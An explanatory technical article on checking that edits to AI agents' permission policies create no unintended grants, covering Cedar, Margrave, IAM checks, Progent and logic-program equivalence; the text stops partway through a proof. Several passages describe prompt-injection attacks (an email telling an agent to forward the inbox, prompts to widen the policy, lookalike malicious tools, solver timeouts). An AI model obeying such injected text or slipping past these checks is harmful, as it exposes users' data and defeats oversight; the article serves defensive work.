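# Verifying that edits to an AI agent's permission policy introduce no unintended grants

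## What is an agent's permission policy, and how can an edit grant too much?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a named tool with particular arguments, such as sending a given text to a given address. A permission policy is the set of rules that determines which tool calls are allowed. Operators, users and language models all write these rules and keep editing them. Sometimes an edit allows a call that nobody meant to allow. The call may be allowed immediately, or only months later, when someone issues a credential or adds a rule that the editor never saw. Verifying an edit means showing, before it takes effect, that it won't allow any such call.

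### From a tool call to a verdict

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services. Each tool has a name and a schema that describes its inputs, and a call contains the name and a set of arguments. For example, a call in the release notes for the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) names the tool `search` and sets the argument `q` to "otters". The model discovers and calls tools on its own, and the protocol's specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a call.

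An enforcement point is the component that receives each call before the tool does, checks it against the policy, and forwards or blocks it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built one as a proxy between the agent and the tool server. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes another, a gateway that intercepts an agent's traffic to its tools. Claude Code, a coding agent, checks calls in the program that surrounds the model. Much of the security comes from keeping the check outside the model, as all three do. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows.

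Rules usually come in three kinds. An allow rule lets a matching call run, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule leaves the decision to a person when the call is made. When comparing policies, it is simplest to treat an ask rule as a denial that holds until the person approves the call.

A call may match several rules, or none. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, explains in *Understanding Cedar policies* how its open-source policy language, Cedar, handles both cases. If any forbid rule matches, the engine refuses the call, even if a permit rule also matches. If at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, the engine allows the call. If no rule matches, it refuses the call by default.

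In AWS's worked example, only a user named John may run a refund tool, and only for refunds of "$500 or less". The rule tests `amount < 500`, so the engine refuses a refund of exactly $500 even though the stated requirement allows it. The reverse mistake, writing `<=` where the author meant `<`, would create a grant that nobody intended.

Forbid rules are useful even when a policy refuses calls by default, because they protect against later mistakes in editing. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains that somebody may later write a broader permit rule by mistake, and the forbid rule will still block the sensitive calls. This protection covers only what somebody thought to forbid, and it lasts only until somebody deletes the forbid rule.

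Systems combine rules differently, so the same edit can have different effects. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, regardless of how specific each rule is, so a new allow rule can never create an exception to a deny rule. In YoloFS, the file system for agents described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a path inherits the policy of its nearest ancestor folder, and a more specific rule overrides the inherited one. If a user denies a folder and later allows one of its subfolders, the subfolder stays denied in Claude Code but becomes accessible in YoloFS.

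*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a test for this part of the design (a harness is the software around the model). The test runs through every combination of rule kind, permission mode and hook result, where a hook is a small program that runs before a call. To pass, the strongest refusal must win every time. The rule that no later layer turns a refusal into an allow is listed in the paper as tested. The paper's own harness does not yet meet a stricter requirement, that all refusals be settled before the harness checks modes and hooks.

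### Who edits the rules

Operators tend to write the first version of a permission policy. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a file for Codex, the company's coding agent. The file lets common harmless commands run without approval, and it blocks specific dangerous ones or requires approval for them.

Users then add to the policy, often without opening a file. When Claude Code asks for approval to run a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which writes a rule to a settings file. The rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. Approving one compound command can save up to five rules. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex similarly writes a command to a rules file when the user adds it to the allow list, so that later runs can skip the prompt. Codex may also propose rules, which OpenAI tells users to review carefully.

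Language models now write policies too. AWS offers a service that turns plain English into Cedar rules, then automatically checks them for conditions that are too permissive or that no call can satisfy. In the prototype from *AC4A* (2026), a user types a request to grant access to the calendar for July, a model drafts the formal permission, and the user reviews it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that existing approaches typically leave the translation from plain English to formal policy to a model call that nobody validates, so the system precisely enforces a policy that may be wrong. AWS's checks partly address this objection because they can catch an obviously suspicious rule, but a plausible rule that differs from what the user meant is harder to catch.

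These policies probably change often, but the closest evidence is indirect. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites studies of thousands of code repositories in which developers frequently updated their instruction files for coding agents. Those files guide the model but grant no permissions. The way Claude Code handles its settings also suggests frequent changes. Teams share the settings through version control, each developer customises them further, and a change applies from the next tool call.

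Agents show many permission prompts, and when a prompt offers to save the user's answer, saving it edits the policy. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds work through a simulated day of agent actions. One group first wrote 140 standing rules and set 114 of them to "ask", which sent most decisions back to them one at a time. In that group, 148 actions outside what the user had requested went through. Users approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Yan also points to Janus, a research system whose assistant turns an answer about one case into a broader rule. In simulations, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

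Claude Code's documentation has an example of a short rule that grants too much. The rule `Bash(devbox run *)` allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command for deleting the files in the current folder, because `devbox run` executes whatever follows it. A reader who does not know devbox can't tell this from the rule's text, and may think the rule only permits using a development environment.

A grant is a call that the policy allows, given the facts that hold. The baseline is the version against which someone compares an edit. An edit is a narrowing if it allows no call that the baseline refused, and an expansion if it allows at least one. Many expansions are deliberate. An unintended grant is a call that the edited policy allows, that the baseline did not allow, and that nobody approved. A failed revocation is a different fault, because the edit grants nothing new. *AC4A* warns that removing one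 permission may leave access in place because an overlapping permission still covers it, so the user is less protected than they think.

### A policy as a logic program

Writing the policy in a notation with an exact meaning, such as logic programming, makes it easier to reason about calls that no one has made yet.

A fact states that something holds. `reviewed(bot1).` records that somebody has reviewed the agent bot1.

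A rule derives new statements from others. For example, the rule `may_deploy(A) :- reviewed(A), oncall(A).` means that agent A may deploy software if A has been reviewed and is on call. Here `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and `A` stands for any agent.

A credential is a statement, such as a role or an approval, that an authority issues and the policy treats as a fact. For example, the service that keeps the duty roster might issue `oncall(bot1).` The policy's author controls the rules but usually not which credentials arrive.

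A Horn rule, such as the deployment rule above, has one conclusion and no negated conditions. Adding facts or rules to a policy made only of Horn rules can add conclusions but never removes any.

Default negation breaks that pattern because a new fact can withdraw an old conclusion. In `may_read(A) :- assigned(A), not suspended(A).`, the condition `not suspended(A)` holds when nothing in the program derives `suspended(A)`, so an agent with no suspension record counts as not suspended.

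The possible sets of conclusions of a program with default negation are called answer sets, or stable models. To check whether a set S of statements is an answer set, we first replace the variables in the program by actual agents. We then delete every rule that has a condition `not p` where p is in S, and remove the negated conditions from the other rules, since they are all true given S. This leaves a set of Horn rules, and S is an answer set if those rules derive exactly S. Many policies have one answer set, but some have several, and some programs have none. For example, the pair `primary(bot1) :- not primary(bot2).` and `primary(bot2) :- not primary(bot1).` has one answer set in which bot1 is primary and another in which bot2 is.

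Deny-overrides can be written as one rule: `allowed(C) :- permit(C), not deny(C).` Refusal by default needs no extra rule, because anything the program cannot derive is treated as false. Because of the `not`, a policy with deny rules is not a Horn program as a whole, even if each permit rule and each deny rule is Horn. Adding a deny rule can remove a grant, and deleting one can create a grant.

Two recent systems use agent policies written in this way. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that checks each action before it runs. Its policies are written in Datalog, a language of facts and rules like those above. For every action, FORGE assembles a small database with three kinds of fact: what the action is, who is requesting it (taken from credentials the monitor has validated), and which earlier messages and tool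 results may have influenced it. It then checks whether Allow or Deny follows from the policy and these facts. If both follow, Deny takes precedence. If neither follows, FORGE applies a default chosen by each deployment, so a FORGE policy does not always refuse by default.

One of their rules is `Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).` Because the negation is in a deny rule, adding an approval fact removes a refusal. Negation has the opposite effect in the `may_read` rule, where adding a `suspended` fact takes access away.

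On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, adding a FORGE policy to a prompting defence cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. FORGE's guarantee assumes that the policy accurately records what the user wants, so if an edit permits an unsafe action, FORGE will permit it too. Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking policies for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment, but they note that such analyses are not always complete for recursive policies.

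*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses answer set programming, in which an author writes rules with default negation and a solver computes the answer sets. The system first vets each tool and later authorises individual calls. Its admission rule, `vetting_decision(T, admit) :- tool(T), not deny_tool(T, _).`, admits every tool for which the program derives no ground for denial. An incomplete set of deny rules can therefore admit a tool that should be denied, and Ravindran and Deochake warn that a deterministic verdict can still be wrong.

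The ToolGuardian evaluation covered 16 tools, half of them malicious, and 20 scenarios of tools in use. ToolGuardian's rules, a hand-coded Python version, and a language model with full instructions all classified the 20 scenarios correctly. Because the scenarios and rules were developed together, the perfect score mainly confirms that the rules match their own specification. The more useful result for edits came from removing the Python version's rules about combinations of calls. It still classified all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but it allowed four multi-step workflows that it should have blocked. Single-call tests alone would have shown no difference between the two versions.

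*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, counting FORGE and an earlier version of it separately. Eleven of them base their policies on formal methods. Five of these use typed languages or Datalog, three use security labels that track the flow of information, and the other three use temporal logic, an optimisation solver and an analysis of code that the agent writes. None of the 21 comes with a proof that its running code applies the policy correctly.

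Only six of the surveyed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow this only between sessions. Two more systems rewrite the policy at run time based on the user's answers and offer no way to prevent or undo the update. The five commercial agents in the survey did better on editing, with exceptions. For example, in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, old sessions kept access to a folder and the user could not revoke it. Michael and Roesner's taxonomy classifies systems by how they specify, derive and enforce policies, but it has no category for comparing a changed policy with the previous version.

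### Four edits that change nothing today

A small policy is enough to show the difficulty. It has two rules and four facts:

```
may_deploy(A) :- reviewed(A), oncall(A).          % rule 1
may_read(A)   :- assigned(A), not suspended(A).   % rule 2

reviewed(bot1).   oncall(bot1).
reviewed(bot2).   assigned(bot1).
```

The enforcement point lets agent A call the deployment tool if `may_deploy(A)` follows from the program, and the file-reading tool if `may_read(A)` does. It refuses all other calls. bot1 is reviewed and on call, so it may deploy. It is also assigned, and no fact or rule makes it suspended, so it may read. bot2 is reviewed but neither on call nor assigned, so it may do neither. The program has one answer set, which contains the four facts, `may_deploy(bot1)` and `may_read(bot1)`, and nothing else.

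Now four people each propose an edit to this baseline.

| Edit | Change to the policy | What it does with today's facts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adds `may_deploy(A) :- contractor(A).` | No agent is a contractor, so the new rule derives nothing. |
| B | Drops `not suspended(A)` from rule 2 | No agent is suspended, so bot1 may read with or without the condition. |
| C | Replaces rule 1 by `trusted(A) :- reviewed(A), oncall(A).` and `may_deploy(A) :- trusted(A).` | bot1 becomes trusted and may deploy, as before. bot2 does not. |
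| D | Adds `may_deploy(A) :- reviewed(A), oncall(A), mfa(A).` | No agent has an `mfa` record, so the new rule derives nothing. |

(`mfa` is short for multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity.)

Each edit looks like routine maintenance. A prepares for outside staff, B removes a condition that has never made a difference, C names a combination that other rules might use, and D adds a stronger login to the deployment rules. Cedar has no direct counterpart to C because, unlike a rule in a logic program, a Cedar policy cannot refer to the result of another.

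After any one of the four edits, the policy yields only the same two grants as the baseline. Edit C also yields `trusted(bot1)`, but no tool depends on it directly. Replaying yesterday's calls will therefore give identical verdicts, and printing all the grants before and after the edit will give identical lists. Neither check covers a contractor credential for bot2, a suspension of bot1, an `mfa` record, or a rule from another team that concludes `trusted`.

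## How can two versions be compared over every possible call?

For a policy P, let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that P allows. An edit is a narrowing exactly when

```
A(new) ⊆ A(old)
```

which means that the old policy allows every call that the new policy allows. If the test fails, at least one call belongs to A(new) but not to A(old), and every such call is a new grant.

For most tools these sets are too large to list. A transfer tool that takes an amount and a recipient accepts a different call for every combination of the two. But the rules that define the sets are short, so a program can work on the rules instead. It turns each policy into a formula that is true for the calls the policy allows, then searches for a call that makes the new formula true and the old one false. If the program proves that no such call exists, the edit allows no call that the old policy denied.

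### Why diffs, tests and replays miss new grants

A text diff shows which lines changed, but the effect of a line depends on the rest of the policy. For example, deleting a forbid rule creates grants if the rule was blocking something, while adding a permit rule creates none if an older rule already allows the same calls.

A test suite covers only the calls its author thought of. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) points out that somebody also has to know the right verdict for each test. It describes a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator hurriedly changes the policy, reloads the page and sees that the information is gone. The reload tests only one request, so the administrator still doesn't know what else the change did.

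Replaying a log of only the calls that went through can reveal new refusals but not new grants, because a new grant is by definition a call that the baseline refuses. A log that also records refused calls is more useful, but it still covers only the calls that agents have tried.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses both a replay and an exhaustive check. VEPA is a guardrail whose rules change while agents are running. A language model first turns each agent action into a record with eight fields, such as the action, data, recipient and authorisation. Field values come from a fixed vocabulary. Each rule pairs conditions on these fields with a verdict of allow or refuse. After each batch of actions, VEPA receives feedback on some of its verdicts, and a second language model proposes patches that add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.

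VEPA's deterministic verifier checks every record that the vocabulary can express and rejects any patch that leaves two rules with opposite verdicts applying to the same record. To check for regressions, VEPA runs each candidate policy only on the labelled examples that the previous policy got right and measures how many the candidate gets wrong. It weighs that score against the number of failures the patch repairs, so a patch can be chosen even though it breaks some old verdicts. On a stream of examples from three safety benchmarks, 3.8% of the previously correct verdicts became wrong with VEPA, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for the four other methods tested.

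A patch can pass both checks and still create a new grant. Suppose no rule covers sending internal files to contractors, and a patch adds a rule that allows it. The conflict check finds nothing because no rule has the opposite verdict, and the replay shows no change if no past example involves contractors. As a further safeguard, VEPA activates a new rule only once enough labelled examples support it, which by default takes 13 supporting examples and no contradictions. But those examples can all come from a small part of what a broad rule covers, and the whole rule then becomes active.

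VEPA's vocabulary is finite, so one could compare its old and new policies exhaustively. The replay would still be useful because it uses labels to test whether verdicts are correct, while a containment test can only detect whether they changed.

### Margrave and Cedar

Fisler and colleagues built Margrave, one of the first tools for comparing access policies in this way. It reads policies written in XACML, a standard language for access rules. Its change-impact analysis takes two versions of a policy and reports which requests receive a different verdict, along with the old and new verdicts.

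Margrave represents each attribute-value pair, such as "role = faculty", as a true-or-false variable. It turns the policy into a decision diagram, a branching structure that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in a verdict of permit, deny or not applicable. A fourth label marks combinations that the user has declared impossible. To compare two versions, Margrave traverses both diagrams together and labels each end point with one of sixteen possible pairs of old and new results. The new grants are the requests that changed from deny or not applicable to permit.

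In the Margrave example, a university's policy lets faculty assign grades and students receive them. A careless edit then adds teaching assistants and gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight changes that grant access, four of which involve external grades. Teaching assistants were supposed to handle only internal grades, so a careful reader would notice the mistake even without a written formal requirement. After the correction, the listed changes involve only teaching assistants and internal grades.

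The comparison depends heavily on what the user declares impossible. Before the user declares that nobody is both faculty and student, Margrave reports violations by people who are both. The declaration removes these violations from the results, but if it is false, it hides real requests. A later version of the policy lets relatives of faculty take courses, and the list of changes includes people who are faculty themselves, such as a professor married to another professor.

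On 2005 hardware, Margrave took about two seconds to load the 50-variable policy of a working conference-management system and 2 milliseconds to compute the change. But it handled only part of XACML and left out complex conditions and varied data types, so it could not analyze a rule such as "amount up to 100". Fisler and colleagues decided against logic programming, arguing that comparing two full logic programs might be as hard as comparing two programs in a general-purpose language.

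Later tools handle numbers and text with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver takes a formula about numbers, strings and other data and looks for values that make it true. It can return "satisfiable" with those values, "unsatisfiable" (no such values exist) or "unknown".

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents Amazon's policy language, which they designed with such comparisons in mind. The language has no general loops, and its translation into solver formulas is sound (if the solver finds no difference, there is none), complete (any difference it finds is real) and decidable (a procedure exists that always reaches an answer). Cedar gives up some expressive power to get these guarantees. Cutler and colleagues write that no earlier authorisation language had such a translation.

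To test whether two sets of policies are equivalent, Cedar's tools build a formula that is satisfiable if one set allows some request that the other does not. In one example, a to-do application has a permit rule that lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and a forbid rule that stops interns from creating lists. An edit then replaces the forbid rule with an exception for interns in the permit rule. The solver finds that an intern named aaron could see his own lists before the edit but not afterwards, because the new permit rule excludes interns from both creating and seeing lists. This mistake only removes access, but the same query would find one that adds it. Translating and solving such queries took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the policies of the example applications.

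A counterexample in Cedar contains a request and the stored data about users, groups and resources. The solver can choose that data freely. A comparison like Cedar's would therefore catch the equivalent of edit B, which dropped the condition about suspension, because the solver can include a suspended agent in the data, even if none exists today.

AWS now offers this as a command-line tool, Cedar Analysis. It compares two policy sets and classifies the result using categories such as "equivalent" and "more permissive".

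### Amazon's checks for new access

Amazon also runs such comparisons on IAM policies, the rules that control what people and programs may do in an AWS account. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (November 2023) announced the checks. AWS suggests that security teams approve conforming policies automatically and review the rest more closely.

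One of the checks, CheckNoNewAccess, compares an existing policy with an updated one. In the example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets users start and stop virtual machines if the machine's "Owner" tag matches their username. The updated policy allows the same two actions without the tag condition. The check returns FAIL, even without a record of anyone trying to stop a colleague's machine.

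FAIL means that the access is new, though the author may have intended it. In another AWS example, an author adds access to file storage, the tool correctly reports new access, and the author confirms that it was intended and continues. Under the instructions in AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the console highlights the statement that grants new access, and authors who did not intend it revise the policy and run the check again. The solver can't judge whether new access was intended because it has no information about what the author was asked to do.

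An organisation can write down part of its intention in advance. AWS suggests a reference policy that sets the maximum access anyone may have, and the same check then tests whether A(new) ⊆ A(reference). The reference policy in AWS's example forbids handing certain sensitive roles to other services. When a developer proposes a change, the check runs automatically and posts any failure as a comment on the proposal. It catches a forbidden permission even if the previous version allowed it. But any new grant within the maximum passes, so a reference policy can't replace the comparison with the baseline.

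Agent policies can now use the same methods. Policy in AgentCore, the AWS feature that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway, uses rules written in Cedar. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS argues that the approach can scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

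AgentCore can run automated checks when someone creates or updates a policy, and AWS documents two settings for them. One rejects a policy if the checks find it overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective, considering all the policies in the engine together. The other only checks that the policy fits the tools' schema. Both settings examine the policy as it now stands, so they can miss a new grant that doesn't make the policy look overly permissive. To find that grant, an operator has to compare the two versions, for example with Cedar Analysis.

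AgentCore also has a mode in which the gateway logs its decisions without enforcing them, which AWS recommends for testing. It helps find rules that block legitimate work. Like a replay, however, it can miss new grants because it covers only the calls that agents make during the trial.

### How Progent checks an update

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the containment test inside the agent's own loop. Progent narrows or expands the policy while the agent works on a task, and it does so as follows:

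1. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside.
2. Progent checks each tool call against the current policy and runs it or blocks it.
3. After a call, a language model decides whether the policy may need an update. It does not see the call's result at this point, so text hidden in the result can't influence the decision.
4. If an update seems necessary, the model drafts a new policy, this time with the result in view.
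5. An SMT solver compares the draft with the current policy. Progent applies a narrowing automatically and asks for approval of an expansion.

In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the first update adds tools for reading email and posting to Slack, which is an expansion. The agent then learns the user's Slack handle, and the second update limits posts to that handle, which is a narrowing. Next, the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If the model follows that instruction and adds a rule for sending email, the solver reports an expansion and the approver can reject it.

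The solver gives the same answer for the useful expansion and the malicious one because both add calls that the old policy refused. Both also came from the text of an email, so only the approver can tell them apart.

Each Progent rule names a tool, an effect (allow or forbid) and conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, match text against a pattern, and combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". A rule also has a fallback, which can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. To check a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and puts the forbid rules first. It then applies the first rule whose conditions hold, or blocks the call if there is none.

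This procedure translates directly into a formula. Suppose a policy has forbid rules with conditions F₁ to Fₘ for some tool, and allow rules with conditions L₁ to Lₙ. A call with arguments v is allowed exactly when

```
Φ(v) = not F₁(v) and ... and not Fₘ(v)
       and (L₁(v) or ... or Lₙ(v))
```

Cedar combines its rules in the same way. If there are no allow rules for the tool, the formula is false for every call.

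An update is a narrowing if, for every tool and all arguments v, Φ_new(v) implies Φ_old(v). Progent checks each tool in turn, using the solver to look for an exception, a v that makes `Φ_new(v) and not Φ_old(v)` true. The update is a narrowing if the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every tool, and an expansion if it finds an exception for any of them.

### A worked example

Suppose the old policy allows transfers up to 100. The new one allows transfers up to 50, and up to 500 when the recipient is payroll. In notation close to Progent's:

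```
Old:  allow transfer when { amount <= 100 }

New:  allow transfer when { amount <= 50 }
      allow transfer when { amount <= 500 and recipient == "payroll" }
```

The query "allowed by new and not by old" is:

```
(amount <= 50 or (amount <= 500 and recipient = "payroll"))
and not (amount <= 100)
```

The second line requires an amount above 100, which rules out the first rule of the new policy. That leaves transfers to payroll of more than 100 and up to 500. The formula is therefore satisfiable, and the solver might return a transfer of 101 to payroll, which is a new grant.

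The edit also takes access away. A transfer of 75 to a supplier satisfies the opposite query, "allowed by old and not by new". Replaying past transfers would therefore be misleading. Every transfer that went through under the old policy was for 100 or less, so the replay would show some new refusals and no new grants, and the edit would seem only to restrict access.

Because this edit both adds and removes calls, whether it counts as an expansion depends on the exact definition. In their overview, Shi and colleagues call an update an expansion if the set of allowed calls becomes "strictly larger", and otherwise a narrowing. Taken literally, that would make this edit a narrowing, because the new set lacks the transfer of 75 and so doesn't contain the old one. Progent would then apply the edit automatically, including the right to send 500 to payroll. Under their formal definition, which Progent's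 update procedure uses, an update is an expansion whenever A(new) is not a subset of A(old), even if it also removes calls.

Whether 101 to payroll is an unintended grant depends on what people wanted, and the finance team may have asked for exactly this rule. A single counterexample can also mislead an approver, who may see only "101 to payroll" and think the limit has gone up by 1 when it has gone up by 400. Showing the whole remaining condition, or at least the largest amount that satisfies it, would be better. Margrave lists all changes, which is an advantage here over a solver that stops at the first example.

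If the author lowers the payroll limit from 500 to 100, the query has no solution, and the edit is a narrowing.

Now suppose the old policy also has a forbid rule, and an edit deletes it:

```
Old:  allow transfer when { amount <= 100 }
      forbid transfer when { recipient == "acme" }

New:  allow transfer when { amount <= 100 }
```

The old formula is `amount <= 100 and not (recipient = "acme")`, and the new one is `amount <= 100`. Only transfers of up to 100 to acme satisfy the query, so the solver might return a transfer of 20 to acme. The text diff is a single deleted line, and nothing in the new policy looks risky.

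Deleting a forbid rule doesn't always create a grant. If the rule had forbidden transfers above 1,000, which no allow rule covers, A(old) and A(new) would be equal and the edit would pass as a narrowing. The rule may still have been useful as protection against later edits. The containment test compares two complete policies, and its result need not hold once someone adds further rules to both. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) makes the same criticism of Margrave and similar tools, which have to start the analysis again after each extension.

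### What Progent guarantees

Shi and colleagues call their guarantee monotonic confinement. Between two approved expansions, each new policy allows a subset of what the previous one allowed:

```
A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ ...
```

The proof is short, because Progent applies an update without approval only if the containment test succeeds. It makes no assumption about the language model that writes the updates, which may be confused or under an attacker's influence, but it requires the solver and the enforcement code to treat the rules the same way. It does not limit what an approver may accept, so a series of approved expansions can add up to more than anyone meant to allow.

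The guarantee covers changes to the policy, but an attacker may not need to change it. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. Such attacks need only calls that the policy already allows.

Progent can also combine a task's policy with a generic policy, a fixed set of rules for all tasks. The generic policy applies first, and the task policy applies only to calls that no generic rule covers. By Shi and colleagues' own definition of A(P), the combination can allow calls that the generic policy does not, although they state that it cannot. In their AgentDojo runs, for example, the generic policy only allowed certain read-only tools. If a task policy then allows sending an email, the combination allows a call that is not in the generic policy's set. However, a task policy can never allow what a generic rule forbids. Monotonic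 confinement also holds, because narrowing the task policy while the generic policy stays fixed can only shrink the set of calls that the combination allows.

### How much the check contributed

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions described earlier, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark, with ten agent scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. GPT-4o was the agent and wrote the policies.

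In these main runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this to represent a careless user, and it makes the results a hard test of the policies that the model wrote. But it also means that the containment test never blocked an update, since even updates the solver labeled as expansions took effect. The reductions therefore come from having a policy and from the quality of the updates.

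Further runs on AgentDojo varied the approver:

| Setting | Initial policy | Later updates | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | None | 39.9% |
| Updates disabled | Accepted | None | 2.5% |
| Approve all | Accepted | All applied | 1.0% |
| Deny all | Accepted | Only narrowings applied | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Manual approval | Reviewed | Expansions reviewed | 0% |

The initial policy accounts for most of the improvement. The clearest measure of the check itself is the difference between approving and denying all expansions, which is less than one percentage point on this benchmark, partly because so few attacks were left to stop. Approving all expansions also gave better security and task completion than disabling updates. A likely reason is that many updates narrow the policy, like the one that limited Slack posts to a single handle.

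Manual approval stopped every attack, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow money transfers without restricting the recipient and would reject any malicious address. The reviewer also corrected the initial policy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing expansions. Yan's study suggests that real users may do much worse.

Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, which need a reviewer's attention. Progent handled the other 94% automatically, including any updates that left the set of allowed calls unchanged, which also count as narrowings. A person who sees a few requests may read them more carefully than one who has to approve every call, although the experiments did not test this.

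Shi and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at policy updates. One added a reminder to "update the policy accordingly" after the malicious instruction, and another told the model to allow all tools. Even with automatic approval, these attacks succeeded only slightly more often than the ordinary ones. The language model apparently didn't follow most of them, which is encouraging but no guarantee. If the model did follow one, the containment test would still protect the user as long as the approver was careful.

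The remaining failures on ASB have a different cause. Most involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues think a person who didn't already know which tools to trust would also struggle to spot them. When they wrote the rules by hand with that knowledge, no attack succeeded.

### When the solver gives no answer

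Progent uses Z3, an SMT solver that can time out or return "unknown". Symbolic form alone doesn't make a question decidable, though Shi and colleagues call the comparison decidable because the policies are symbolic. Even a decidable question can take longer than a running agent can wait.

Progent applies an update if A(new) ⊆ A(old) and otherwise asks for approval. Read strictly, this rule safely sends the update to the approver when the solver can't determine whether the containment holds. But a program that accepts an update unless the solver returns a counterexample would also accept it after a timeout. An attacker who could influence the draft might then add complicated text patterns until the solver timed out. The program should accept an update only when the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every tool.

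The time limit also means that the same update might pass on a fast computer and need approval on a slow one. ShoreGuard, which uses Z3 to check policies for agents' sandboxes, gives each query five seconds by default, and policies with thousands of rules may need more. Cedar's restrictions make timeouts less likely, and its average of 75.1 milliseconds is well under five seconds, but a decidable language does not guarantee that every query will finish in time.

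If the solver times out, it has neither found an example of a new grant nor ruled one out, so the approver has to judge the update from its text. This is harder than usual, so simplifying the rules and running the query again may be better than asking for approval straight away.

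## When do two rule sets stay interchangeable whatever is added later?

A rule in a logic program, unlike one in Cedar or Progent, can use another rule's result, so the effect of an edit may depend on rules elsewhere. Edit C, which lets `trusted` agents deploy, grants nothing new until another team adds a rule that derives `trusted(A)` or an outside service issues `trusted(A)` as a credential.

Programmers who simplify logic programs face the same problem. A simplification can be correct for one part of a program but wrong for the whole, because two equivalent programs can produce different results when the same rules are added to both (Eiter, Fink and Woltran, 2005, *Semantical Characterizations and Complexity of Equivalences in Answer Set Programming*). Logicians therefore distinguish several kinds of equivalence, which differ in what can be added later.

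### Four strengths of agreement

Let Old be the baseline's rules and New the edited rules. An input fact is a fact whose predicate no rule in either version derives, such as `reviewed(bot1)`. Write grants(P) for the calls that a policy P allows and AS(P) for its answer sets. Old and New can agree in four ways, each more demanding than the one before:

```
Today's facts D0:     grants(New ∪ D0) = grants(Old ∪ D0)

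All input facts:      grants(New ∪ D) = grants(Old ∪ D)
                      for every set D of input facts

Uniform equivalence:  AS(New ∪ F) = AS(Old ∪ F)
                      for every set F of facts

Strong equivalence:   AS(New ∪ R) = AS(Old ∪ R)
                      for every set R of rules and facts
```

Uniform equivalence covers added facts about any predicate, including those that the policy normally derives from its rules. For example, somebody might add `trusted(bot2)` directly, without the review and the duty shift that the rule requires. Uniform and strong equivalence also compare whole answer sets, not just the grants, because a later rule can use any conclusion.

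Each kind of agreement has a one-sided version, in which New may derive less than Old but never more. For today's facts and for all input facts, we replace `=` by `⊆`. A Horn program P always has exactly one answer set, which we can call M(P), so the one-sided version of uniform equivalence is

```
M(New ∪ F) ⊆ M(Old ∪ F)   for every set F of facts
```

This relation is called uniform containment. If default negation leads to several answer sets or none, the one-sided version depends on whether the enforcement point requires an allowed call to appear in every answer set or in at least one.

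The four edits to the small policy distinguish between most of these notions. Where the versions differ, the table gives a fact that reveals the difference.

| Edit | Today's facts | All input facts | Any added facts | Any added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (contractors may deploy) | Same | Differ: `contractor(bot2)` | Differ | Differ |
| B (drops the suspension condition) | Same | Differ: `suspended(bot1)` | Differ | Differ |
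| C (introduces `trusted`) | Same | Same | Differ: `trusted(bot2)` | Differ |
| D (adds a rule with `mfa`) | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### The proof for Horn rules

Rule 1 of the small policy is a Horn rule, and so are all the rules that edits A, C and D add. For Horn rules, one short proof covers both later facts and later rules.

A set of statements is a model of a rule if it contains the rule's conclusion whenever it contains all the rule's conditions. A Horn program has a least model, which is a subset of every other model and contains exactly what the program derives. Old entails a rule if every model of Old is also a model of that rule.

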